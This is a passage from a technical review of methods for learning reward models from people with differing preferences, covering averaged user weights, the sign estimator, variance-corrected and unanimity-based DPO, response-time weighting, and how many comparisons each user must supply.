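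This kind of recalibration can't make the model predict that Ana and Ben prefer different responses. With a positive slope, it never changes which of two responses scores higher, and the model's accuracy at picking the preferred response was 68.3% both before and after. The offset also cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability of a choice. Raj found that personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the gain comes from accounting for how people use the rating scale. On MultiPref, which contains ordinal preferences instead of numerical ratings, the error fell by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%.

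Demographic information would have been a poor substitute for the ratings. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained participants' slopes and offsets. The only clear relationship was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

Shrinkage also works less well for unusual people, because it moves their estimates towards an average that they are far from. In Raj's test, the method helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%. People from underrepresented groups may be hurt more often if they also supply fewer ratings, so Raj recommends checking the results for minorities.

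### From many reward models to one policy

User-level reward models only score responses, so a developer still has to decide how to generate the responses. The simplest way is to sample several and return the one with the highest reward for that user. Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy for each shared feature and blending the policies according to the user's weights. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the user's vector as an input.

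A developer who wants one policy for everyone can average the users' rewards instead. With shared features, this only requires averaging their weights:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^\top\phi(x,y)=\bar w^\top\phi(x,y).$$

The result is an ordinary reward model, and the rest of the RLHF pipeline stays the same. Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the short response gets a reward of 2 and the detailed one 2.5. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of their comparisons would rank the responses the same way, but the difference would be 0.3 instead of 0.5 because the pooled model underweights Ben's stronger preference.

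LoRe's training loss averages each user's comparisons before averaging over users, which also stops prolific annotators from dominating. In a pooled dataset, someone who makes 4,000 comparisons has 40 times as much influence on the loss as someone who makes 100.

The average is only as accurate as the individual estimates, and the strongest preferences are the hardest to measure. In the earlier two-type example, the 30% minority valued response A at −10 relative to B, and would almost certainly reject it in all ten of ten comparisons. Someone who valued it at −3 would have a 62% chance of doing the same. Ten rejections therefore barely distinguish the two values, even though the average utility is −2.3 if the minority's value is −10 and −0.2 if it is −3. If shrinkage moved the minority's estimate up to −2, the average would become +0.1 and A would rank above B. Comparing B with milder versions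 of A would help, because people's choices would be less predictable and so reveal more about how strong their preferences are.

What the estimates shrink towards also matters. If everyone supplies the same amount of data, shrinking towards the true population mean leaves the average unchanged, but shrinking towards a pooled reward model's scores brings back some of the error the developer was trying to remove. With a weight of 0.24 on each user's own data, 76% of that error would remain. A developer who only wants average utility can skip the individual estimates and use the mean tastes from a mixed logit.

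Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards can have very different scales for different users. If the model predicts all of a user's choices correctly, it can improve the fit further just by making that user's rewards larger. They solve this problem by replacing each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to another one drawn from the data, so everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1.

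This works well for training a policy that adapts to each user, which is what they use it for. But it would defeat the purpose of averaging, because the average of these probabilities over users is the Borda count, and an ordinary pooled reward model already ranks responses by Borda count.

Freedman avoids the problem of scale by having the user-level reward models vote. A language model writes several candidate responses, a "jury" of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because adding a near-copy of one candidate doesn't change the result. To keep up with changing values, the developer can periodically collect a few comparisons from new people, fit each person's weights on the existing features and add them to the jury. Freedman demonstrated the system with simulated annotators representing the moral values of the sixteenth,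 twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The choice of jurors and the voting rule could each substantially affect the outcome.

Voting makes it easy to see how the system reached a decision, but rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels. In the two-type example, a representative jury would choose response A by 70 votes to 30, which is the same mistake the pooled model makes.

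## Correcting the shared model without full user histories

A developer who plans to release one policy needs to know only what people value on average, not what each person likes. One way to find that average is to estimate everyone's tastes first, but this requires a linked history from each annotator. Some researchers instead keep the shared reward model and try to correct the estimate of the average directly. They either change the loss function or collect a little more data from each annotator, such as a second comparison or the time taken to choose.

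### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues start from a fact about majorities. Let $t$ be the average difference in utility between responses A and B, and let $\varepsilon$ be one person's departure from that average. A wins this share of comparisons:

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Suppose tastes are symmetric: for each person with a departure of $\varepsilon$, there is another with $-\varepsilon$. If $t=0$, the first person chooses A with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon)$ and the second with probability $1-\sigma(\varepsilon)$, so together they choose it half the time and $g(0)=\frac12$. Since $g$ rises with $t$, people choose A in more than half of comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher.

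For example, if half the population values A at +3 relative to B and half at −1, the average is +1 and A wins 61% of the time. If everyone valued A at +1, A would win 73% of the time. The win rate is a poor measure of how much better A is on average, but it is correctly above 50% in both cases.

A pooled reward model is fitted to win rates, which can lead to mistakes even when tastes are symmetric. In the earlier example of detail and humour, people are on average indifferent to humour. A response with 0.1 more detail and 1 less humour than its rival therefore has 0.1 higher average utility, and it wins 51.9% of comparisons. But the pooled model gives humour some weight, so it scores this response below its rival and predicts a win rate of about 48%. Cross-entropy barely penalises an error that small and penalises poor predictions for one-sided pairs much more, so the model fits the one-sided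 pairs well but gets some close ones the wrong way round.

The sign estimator replaces cross-entropy with a loss that counts mistakes. The loss is 1 if the reward model scores the rejected response higher and 0 if it scores the chosen one higher. When tastes are symmetric, average utility ranks every pair the way the majority does, so no other scores make fewer mistakes on average.

This loss is hard to minimise. A small change to the reward model usually leaves every ranking as it was, so the loss stays flat and gradient descent gets no guidance. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Aouad and colleagues therefore train on a smooth approximation, which is equivalent to minimising

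$$1-\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

$\lambda$ increases from 1 to 15 during training, which gradually turns the curve into a step. The rest of the pipeline stays the same.

The smoothed loss limits the influence of any one comparison. When the reward model scores the rejected response higher by 5, the cross-entropy loss is about 5, and when the gap is 10, it is about 10. With $\lambda=1$, the smoothed loss is 0.993 and 0.99995 in those two cases. Researchers often replace a right-or-wrong loss with a convex one because it is easier to minimise. However, the standard choice is the logistic loss, which is the same as cross-entropy here, so using it would produce the pooled model again.

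Because the sign estimator counts mistakes, its result also depends less on which responses developers compare. In the earlier example, the pooled model's top choice depended on how often response 3 was sampled. The majority in that example ranks the three responses in the same order as average utility, so with enough data the sign estimator would put response 2 first however often response 3 was sampled.

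### Direction without strength

If utilities are weighted sums of features, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average taste vector but not its length. It can show that people care twice as much about accuracy as about brevity, but not how much they care about either. The missing length matters little for training a policy, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty $\beta$, which developers have to tune anyway.

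Without a linear model, the guarantee covers only the order of responses. Suppose three responses have average utilities of 0, 1 and 10, the original policy gives them equally often, and $\beta=1$. The best policy would almost always give the third. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 put the responses in the same order, but a policy trained on them would give the third only 67% of the time.

For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving that angle therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

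The rate is slower because only close calls help correct a small error. If the estimate is off by a small angle $\alpha$, it misranks a share of pairs roughly proportional to $\alpha$. People split almost evenly on those pairs, with win rates within about $\alpha$ of 50%, so the extra mistakes amount to about $\alpha^2$. The random noise in that amount is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. Setting the two equal gives $\alpha\approx n^{-1/3}$.

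This is still a large improvement on earlier estimators for the same problem, whose exponent shrinks as the number of features grows. At a rate of $n^{-1/10}$, for example, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. But the constants in the new bound also depend on the number of features, so a developer can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy. The theorem also assumes that the original loss is minimised exactly, and the smoothed version only approximates that loss.

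### When the majority is wrong

The sign estimator fails on the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticise pooling, in which 70% of people mildly prefer A and 30% strongly reject it. A wins just over half of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled model does. Both also make the same mistake on the three summaries. Without further assumptions, no loss function could fix this using only anonymous comparisons.

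The sign estimator's benefit therefore depends on tastes being roughly symmetric. Aouad and colleagues call this assumption mild and point out that it holds in economists' standard model, a mixed logit in which tastes follow a bell curve. But in the cases that most worry critics of pooling, tastes are usually lopsided. For example, a method that follows the majority would still leave poorer students without information about the Pell Grant.

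The paper's general version of the assumption is also slightly too weak. It requires symmetric departures for each response separately, but the proof needs them for the difference between two responses. Suppose three equally common types depart from the average by −1, 0 and +1 on response A, and by 0, +1 and −1 on response B. Each list is symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and +2. If A and B have the same average utility, A wins only 47% of comparisons. The linear version avoids this problem because it assumes that whole taste vectors are symmetric.

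*MixDPO* (2026) also changes the model behind the loss, but does so by treating the strength of a preference as a random quantity, as in a mixed logit, and inferring its distribution from the comparisons. It is motivated by the case where people agree on which response is better but differ in how sharply they distinguish the two. That case covers a decisive annotator and a hesitant one, but not Ana and Ben, who disagree about which response is better.

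### The test against expectation-maximisation

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on the same 200 simulated people as the pooled model. These were "digital twins", each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The researchers chose half of them to cover the range of survey answers and the rest at random. GPT-4o-mini gave the probability that each twin would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate each twin's tastes and the true average, which they could compare with each method's estimate.

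The table gives the results for the original personas and for three versions in which the researchers exaggerated the differences between them.

| Spread of tastes | Angle from true average, pooled | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misranked, pooled | Pairs misranked, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.24° | 41.55° | 11.60% | 8.21% |
| 2 times as wide | 65.89° | 43.36° | 12.58% | 8.92% |
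| 2.8 times | 70.85° | 47.11° | 15.42% | 9.95% |
| 3.5 times | 74.36° | 49.68° | 18.21% | 11.2% |

The angles make both methods look worse than they are. If the features were independent and varied equally, an angle of 63° would mean misranking 35% of pairs. The actual share is 11.6%, so much of the error must lie in combinations of features that rarely distinguish one response from another. The share of misranked pairs is the more useful measure. The sign estimator reduced it by 29%, although the reduction is given as about 40% in the paper's text.

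The sign estimator did better at every level of disagreement, even though the personas' tastes were not exactly symmetric. But its handling of disagreement may not be the main reason. Doubling the spread of tastes quadruples their variance, which should greatly increase the damage from ignoring disagreement, yet the gap between the two methods grew only from 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Much of the original gap may come from another difference between the losses, such as how well each works with limited data and 2,880 features. Testing both methods on personas with identical tastes could settle this.

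The researchers also compared the sign estimator with Chakraborty and colleagues' version of EM, which assigns each user to exactly one group. EM with two groups did better than pooling, but three and five groups did worse than two, perhaps because each group had less data or because EM had grouped users poorly. The sign estimator did better than all three EM versions without using data on who made each comparison.

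This is weak evidence against panel data in general. The paper describes a dataset of 4,000 simulated users, drawn repeatedly from the 200 personas, with five comparisons each. That makes 20,000 comparisons, but the headline results are for 200,000, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the extra comparisons came from more users with five each, EM had very little information about each user. On average, two personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in how likely they were to choose a response. If one group picks a style 55% of the time and another picks it 45% of the time, five comparisons would place a user in the correct group only 59% of the time. If the extra comparisons came from the same 4,000 users, each would have made 50, raising the figure to about 76%.

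The paper also gives two formulas for combining the groups' tastes. One weights each group by its number of users, while the other weights all groups equally, which gives the wrong average if their sizes differ. The only panel-data method it tested was hard-assignment EM. A natural alternative would be a mixed logit, which can estimate average tastes without sorting users into groups, but in its usual form also assumes that tastes are symmetric.

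According to the summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Aouad and colleagues also tested the sign estimator on real human-feedback datasets, and it predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. Real data makes the test more relevant, but nobody knows the true average utility of a real population, so researchers usually count how many choices a model predicts correctly. The sign estimator's loss is designed to maximise that count. High accuracy would show that it is a good shared predictor, but a shared predictor can be right about most choices and still rank A first in the 70/30 example.

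### Two comparisons from each person

Shirali and colleagues collect some of the missing information instead of assuming that tastes are symmetric. The developer only needs to be able to link two comparisons by the same person. Linking them shows how widely tastes vary, much as asking people the same question again does.

Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons with B. Perhaps everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, or perhaps half the population chooses it with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. If people answered the same question twice, independently, the share choosing A both times would be the average of the squared probabilities:

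| Population | A wins one comparison | Same person chooses A twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.6^2=0.36$ |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 | 0.6 | $(0.9^2+0.3^2)/2=0.45$ |

The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the choice probabilities in the second population. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an approximate variance for the utilities, $V$. Shirali and colleagues use $V$ to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts that A wins with probability $\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the difference in reward implied by the policy. Their first-order corrected DPO predicts

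$$\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has $\alpha=0$, and the theory suggests $\alpha=1$.

In the divided population, A's true average advantage is 0.67. Ordinary DPO would fit 0.41, the value that gives a 60% win rate when all users have the same preferences. With $\alpha=1$, the solution nearest to 0.41 is 0.70, so the correction removes most of the error.

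The correction works less well when people disagree strongly, because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small differences in taste. In the 70/30 example, the same calculation moves A's fitted advantage from +0.05 to +0.09, farther from the true value of −2.3.

Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a second model on pairs of different comparisons to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, then apply it to two copies of the same comparison. This avoids the problem of people remembering their first answer, but the estimate depends on how well the second model generalises. A developer needs to know only that the same person made both comparisons in each pair, and can discard any other record of who that was.

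The researchers tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, not on a language model. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response instead of the two that the best policy favoured. Corrected DPO already favoured those two with $\alpha=1$, and stronger corrections brought it closer to the best policy.

### Learning only from agreement

Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer with much richer data, who can ask one representative of every user type about each pair of responses. They prove that DPO can then learn the policy that maximizes average utility if it trains only on pairs where all the representatives agree.

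The proof relies on a convenient property of the Bradley-Terry model. If $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s difference in utility between A and B, that type's odds of choosing A are $e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}.$$

The sum in the exponent is the average difference multiplied by the number of types. DPO can therefore fit the unanimous choices with its usual loss, after multiplying its reward differences by the number of types.

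With the rewards from the earlier example, Ana values the short response at +1 relative to the detailed one and Ben values it at −2, so the average is −0.5. They both choose the short response 8.7% of the time and both choose the detailed one 23.7% of the time. The first probability divided by the second is 0.37, or $e^{-1}$. Half of that exponent is −0.5, which equals the average.

But Ana and Ben disagree the other 68% of the time, and the method discards those comparisons. It discards more when there are more types of user or when they disagree more strongly. A panel of ten with the population's 70/30 split would agree unanimously about once in 10,000 attempts. When it did, it would almost certainly choose B, the response with the higher average utility.

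Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy's probabilities must ignore every split vote if it is to find the right policy. For example, suppose that the first two of four types choose A and the other two choose B. The odds of this result against its exact opposite are $e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2-\Delta_3-\Delta_4}$. These odds depend on how the types' reward differences vary, and they can take any value even when the average difference is fixed. The policy has only one reward difference for the pair, so it can't represent this variation.

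The theorem applies only to training the policy directly. A developer can still use every comparison by fitting a reward model for each type of user, averaging their scores, relabelling the data with the average and then running ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues suggest this method but acknowledge that it requires training and storing several models, which a shared model was meant to avoid.

They tested the unanimity loss on the relabelled chatbot conversations they had used to test pooling.

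| Method | Agreement with average utility, standard loss | Agreement, unanimity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both improved by 4.3 points, but the test left out the method's main drawback, its need for more annotation. The researchers resampled the three types' choices until they agreed, so every pair of responses produced a usable label. The standard loss used one choice per pair, from a random type. With a fixed annotation budget, the unanimity loss would have had far fewer pairs to train on. Real annotators would also tend to repeat their first answers, so a developer couldn't keep asking until they agreed.

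### Response times

Linking two comparisons still requires some record of who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by asking each person to choose from three responses. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how long each choice takes, which requires neither links nor extra responses. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time may indicate the strength of a preference, which the choice alone does not show.

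To turn times into utilities, they use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves randomly. On average, the total drifts at a rate $v$, the person's difference in utility between A and B. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary, $b$, and B when it reaches $-b$. Anyone looking only at the choices would see the Bradley-Terry model, with $P(A\succ B)=\sigma(2bv)$. The average time to decide is

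$$\frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v},$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With $b=\frac12$, the choice probabilities match those in the earlier examples. Someone who values A at −5 and someone who values it at −10 will both choose B more than 99% of the time, but the second person will decide about twice as fast.

This is enough to separate the three populations that produced identical win rates earlier. Times are in arbitrary units.

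| Population | A wins | Average time to choose A | Average time to choose B | Average utility of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% value A at +1, 30% at −10 | 51.2% | 0.23 | 0.12 | −2.3 |
| Everyone values A at +0.05 | 51.2% | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 33.2% value A at +10, 66.8% at −1 | 51.2% | 0.11 | 0.23 | +2.7 |

In the first population, people choose B faster on average, because those who strongly reject A don't hesitate. In the third, most of the fast choices are for A.

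Echenique and colleagues convert each choice into a number whose average is the average utility difference between the two responses. They record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then multiply by a weight that depends on the response time. With $b=\frac12$, the weight is 8 for a choice that takes 0.05 time units, 0.42 for one that takes 0.23, and about 0.01 for one that takes 0.5. They prove that only one smooth weighting function gives the right average for every distribution of tastes. When responses have known features, a linear regression on these numbers estimates the population's average tastes. The method works even if annotators are anonymous and each makes only one comparison.

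The boundary $b$ represents caution, and the weights depend on it. It can't be estimated from choices alone, because a cautious person with mild preferences makes the same choices as a hasty person with strong ones. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses by averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the response times $t$, with $\lambda$ large enough that slow responses contribute almost nothing. This works because wider boundaries make very fast responses rarer, whatever people's preferences. Even a large dataset contains few such responses, so the estimate improves slowly as data is added.

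In simulations, adding data eventually stopped reducing the error of a pooled Bradley-Terry model but kept reducing the new method's error. The researchers also tested both methods on real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one up to a year later. They fitted a separate model to each person's roughly 140 choices, averaged the results, and checked how closely each method could recover that average from anonymous data. With 5,000 choices, the direction estimated from response times was about 4° from that average, compared with 6° or 7° for the pooled model. This is encouraging, but both methods were close, and the choices involved only two features, money and delay.

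When people compare two chatbot responses, they may spend most of the time reading. Even a fixed reading time makes the original estimate of the boundary grow without limit as the data accumulate. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but not for one that varies. They suggest that developers could handle long responses by adding a feature to the utility model. That seems unlikely to be enough, because such a feature makes one response more attractive than the other, while extra reading delays the choice of either.

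If annotators differ in caution, and therefore in their boundaries, the estimate converges on the lowest boundary in the population. The method then gives too little weight to people who deliberate longer. Developers can estimate a separate boundary for each task or annotation interface, but they can't estimate one for each person from a single choice.

Giving fast choices large weights is also risky because an annotator who clicks without reading would appear to have extremely strong preferences. So would Ben, if he always picks the longer answer at a glance but hardly minds which one he gets. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, reports that response times are often noisy and confounded as measures of preference strength.

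Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so Echenique and colleagues could not test their method on comparisons of chatbot responses. They argue that developers should start recording response times, since this requires almost no extra resources and no tracking of individuals.

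## How many comparisons each user must supply

Correcting a shared reward model requires only one or two comparisons from each user. Predicting what a particular user wants requires more, and the number depends on how strong the user's tastes are and how many of those tastes the developer wants to measure.

### One taste

Start with one number, such as Ana's difference in utility between a short answer and a detailed one. An estimate from $n$ comparisons has a variance of about $4/n$ when her choices are close to even, as in the earlier shrinkage example, so its standard error is about

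$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose her true difference is 0.5, so she picks the short answer 62% of the time. The last column shows how often her choices would correctly identify her favourite, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| Comparisons | Standard error | Chance of finding her favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 72% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99% |

With five comparisons, the standard error is larger than the taste being estimated. It takes more than 60 for a 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.5 to exclude zero. Strong tastes take far fewer comparisons to detect. If Ana's difference were 2, five comparisons would identify her favourite 99% of the time, which helps explain why experiments on simulated users with extreme tastes need so little data.

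The number of comparisons Ana must supply also depends on how much the responses differ. If the two answers in each comparison differ half as much in length, the standard error of her estimated taste for length doubles, and she needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same precision.

### Many tastes

A user-level reward model has to estimate several weights. If features vary independently and choices are close to even, the variance of the error in a predicted reward difference is about $4k/n$, where $k$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of comparisons. To match the accuracy of a one-weight model fitted to 20 comparisons, a model with six weights needs 120 comparisons, and one with 4,096 weights needs about 82,000. At one comparison a minute, 82,000 comparisons would take a user about 170 eight-hour days.

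These figures assume that the developer knows nothing about Ana in advance. Shrinking the estimate of her tastes towards the population's reduces the number of comparisons she must supply, but not by enough to make fitting thousands of free weights practical.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* gives a more general result. It considers $N$ users who each make $n$ comparisons and share a set of learned features, and it limits how far each user's policy can fall short of the best policy for that user. Without the constants, the limit is about

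$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,C}{Nn}+\frac{k+\log N}{n}},$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of the whole set of reward models. If the shared features are combinations of $d$ original ones, $C$ is roughly $dk+Nk$. The $dk$ part is the cost of learning the shared features. Everyone's comparisons help to pay it, so it becomes negligible as users join. The other terms are the cost of learning personal weights, and they fall only when each user supplies more data. With an unrelated model for every user, $C$ would be about $Nd$, and adding users wouldn't help at all.

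The paper also proves that no method can guarantee every user a shortfall much smaller than $\sqrt{k/n}$. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from the user, no matter how much data other people supply. This is a worst-case result, so shrinkage can still do better for users with common tastes.

Sorting users into $K$ groups avoids estimating personal weights but adds another error because no group's model fits all its members exactly. If people's taste for detail follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, treating everyone alike leaves a mean squared error of 1. Two equal groups would reduce this to 0.36, and four well-chosen groups to 0.12, if everyone is in the right group. But placing a user correctly takes more comparisons with four groups than with two.

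The paper's bound for groups has the same two parts. As $K$ rises, the error from lumping people together falls and the error from limited data grows. The data error shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it would take sixteen times as many comparisons. This rate is probably too pessimistic for well-separated groups, because the proof must cover every possible way of sorting the users. In the earlier example of two equal groups with clearly different tastes, five comparisons identified a user's group with 97% confidence.

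### More people or longer histories

Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 comparisons. The comparisons could come from 4,000 people who make five each, or from 200 people who make 100 each. The table gives approximate standard errors under these two plans and one in between, for a single taste whose variance across the population is $\tau^2=0.25$.

| Plan | Population's average taste | Variance of tastes | One annotator's own taste |
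|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people × 5 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 people × 20 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.45 |
| 200 people × 100 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.20 |

The first column comes from

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+4/n}{N}}.$$

More comparisons per person reduce the $4/n$ term, which is noise in people's choices, but only more people reduce the error from drawing an unusual sample. The average is therefore most accurate with many people. Going all the way to 20,000 people with one comparison each would reduce its standard error only slightly, to 0.015, and the developer could no longer tell differences in taste from noise.

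Shrinkage and mixed logit both depend on an estimate of how much tastes vary between people. The best number of comparisons per person for estimating this variance, $\tau^2$, is about $4/\tau^2$, which is 16 here and would be 4 if the variance were 1.

Long histories are best for learning the annotators' own weights, but those weights are useful only if the annotators are also the users. Otherwise, the developer mainly needs the annotators' data to learn the shared features and the range of tastes.

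Five comparisons from each of 4,000 annotators, or 100 from each of 200, give 20,000 comparisons for learning the shared features, but the larger group is safer for learning rare preferences. If 1% of people care about something that nobody else notices, we should expect 40 of them among 4,000 annotators and two among 200. They would supply about 200 comparisons in either case, but two people may also have other preferences in common, which a model could mistake for this one. A group of 200 also has a 13% chance of including none of them.

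Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reach a similar conclusion about prediction error. They ask how far a reward model's average loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. For a given model and a large number of annotators, the gap is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{2g\left(\frac{W}{Nn}+\frac{B}{N}\right)}.$$

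Here $W$ is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, $B$ is how much the average loss varies between people, and $g$ depends on the level of confidence. With a fixed budget, $Nn$ doesn't change, so the first term is the same for every plan. The second term is 20 times larger with 200 people than with 4,000. It also doesn't fall as $n$ rises, so a small group of annotators leaves some error no matter how many comparisons each one makes.

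The bound is smallest when each person makes a single comparison. Barreto and colleagues treat this as a guide to the trade-off and accept that it may not be feasible. Collecting only one comparison per person would also defeat the purpose of a user-level model, which needs repeated choices from each person. The bound limits the gap between training and test performance for a model that already exists, but it doesn't show whether the data were good enough to find the right model.

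In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from real people. They repeatedly drew small groups from samples designed to match the British and American populations, let each group choose its favourite language model, and checked how highly the whole sample rated that model. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that suited the population less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also tended to choose worse for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Adding annotators therefore helps most if they resemble the people the model will serve.

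### What a new user must supply

Once the shared features exist, a new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate a few weights. Barreto and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses, to test how many that is. They defined 13 traits, such as the length of a response and its number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. Their reward model learned its own features from the simulated choices. They then tested it on 500 users who were not in its training data.

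About 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new user, and more helped only slightly. With ten comparisons and 32 learned features, it predicted around 70% of choices. Neural networks with more personal parameters did poorly, probably because ten comparisons were too few to train them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two older language models, did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts.

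Barreto and colleagues also retrained only the final layer of an ordinary pooled reward model on the ten comparisons, but this didn't improve its predictions. They suggest that a pooled model never learns the features on which people differ. However, the final layer also has far more weights than ten comparisons can determine, and the test doesn't show which problem caused the result.

Real users would probably need to supply more than 30 comparisons. The simulated users always chose the response with the higher score, even when the two scores were almost equal. Real users are less consistent, so each choice gives less information about their preferences.

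The number of comparisons needed also depends on how well the shared components separate different tastes. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, used a reward model with several small scoring functions and a router that sets each function's weight for a given prompt. In the usual version, the functions behaved almost identically. The researchers changed the training objective to make them specialise, then adapted both versions to new preferences by updating only the router. After 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points in the specialised version and 9.6 in the usual one. However, specialisation lowered general accuracy by two to three points in another test.

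#### Differences between the annotators

A new user's comparisons can't add a feature that the annotators' choices never revealed, as in the earlier example of idioms. If all the annotators care about humour and brevity equally, the model can learn only the sum of the two qualities, so it can't represent a new user who likes short answers and dislikes jokes.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a formal condition on user diversity. Users' weights must together cover every direction in feature space that could change which response is best for someone, but they need not cover the others. Kang measures failure by regret, which is the reward a user loses when the model's top choice isn't the user's own. If the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, but otherwise Kang concludes that it must grow at least as fast as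 the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The first half of this result is sound, but the second never applies in the setting Kang describes. Kang assumes a fixed set of users, a closed and bounded set of possible reward models, and a minimum margin between each user's best response and the next best. The diversity condition could fail only if two reward models gave all these users almost identical scores yet ranked different responses highest, and the minimum margin rules this out. The paper's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset doesn't assume diversity.

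Diversity among the original users matters for new users, because a new user may care about a direction that nobody in the training data did. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* extends its bound to new users only by assuming that the existing users' weights are spread over all $k$ directions. To meet that assumption, a developer should recruit people with different preferences, not just more people with similar ones.

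Kang also proves that, with a fixed dataset, expected regret eventually falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. This is much faster than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate above, because the minimum margin means that a nearly correct model already picks every user's best response. But the exponential decline may begin only after many comparisons. In Kang's online simulation of ten users and 400,000 comparisons, regret had levelled off by the halfway point, when each user had made about 20,000.

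#### Topics and changing tastes

A count of comparisons can also be misleading if they are all about one subject. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) describes an annotator who preferred numbered steps for an answer about cooking lasagne but flowing prose for one about last-minute revision. If a user's tastes are different for each topic, 20 comparisons spread over four topics provide only five for each, which raises the standard error from 0.45 to 0.89.

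This example doesn't prove that the annotator is unusual. Most people may want steps in a recipe, and a pooled reward model can learn that because its input includes the prompt. Users need to supply comparisons on several topics only to the extent that their differences from the average vary by topic.

Users' tastes may also change over time. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated such changes in PRISM. After the change, a model that received no further feedback chose worse responses than random selection. Old data can still be useful, because someone who stops wanting short answers probably still wants accurate ones. The paper's method therefore revises only the preferences that it has become unexpectedly bad at predicting, and it did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Because the changes were simulated, the experiment doesn't show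 how quickly real users' comparisons go out of date.

### What public datasets contain

*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences. The table compares five datasets that researchers use or might use. Most of its figures come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

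| Dataset | Link between comparisons and people | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | None | 115 | Unknown for each person; mean about 1,470 |
| Reddit summaries | Worker codes | Ten in Li and colleagues' experiment | Mean over 2,300 in that experiment |
| Arena | Voters are anonymous | Anyone who visits the site | No set number |
| PRISM | Persistent codes and detailed profiles | 1,500 | Median 19 |
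| Community Alignment | Persistent codes | 3,603 | Median 67 |

HH-RLHF's annotators made enough comparisons to reveal many of their individual tastes, but the public data don't show who made which comparison. Panel-data methods can use Arena's votes only in releases that identify each visitor by the same code every time they vote. Kirk and colleagues say that Arena's voters come from a narrow community and tend to ask about coding and other practical tasks.

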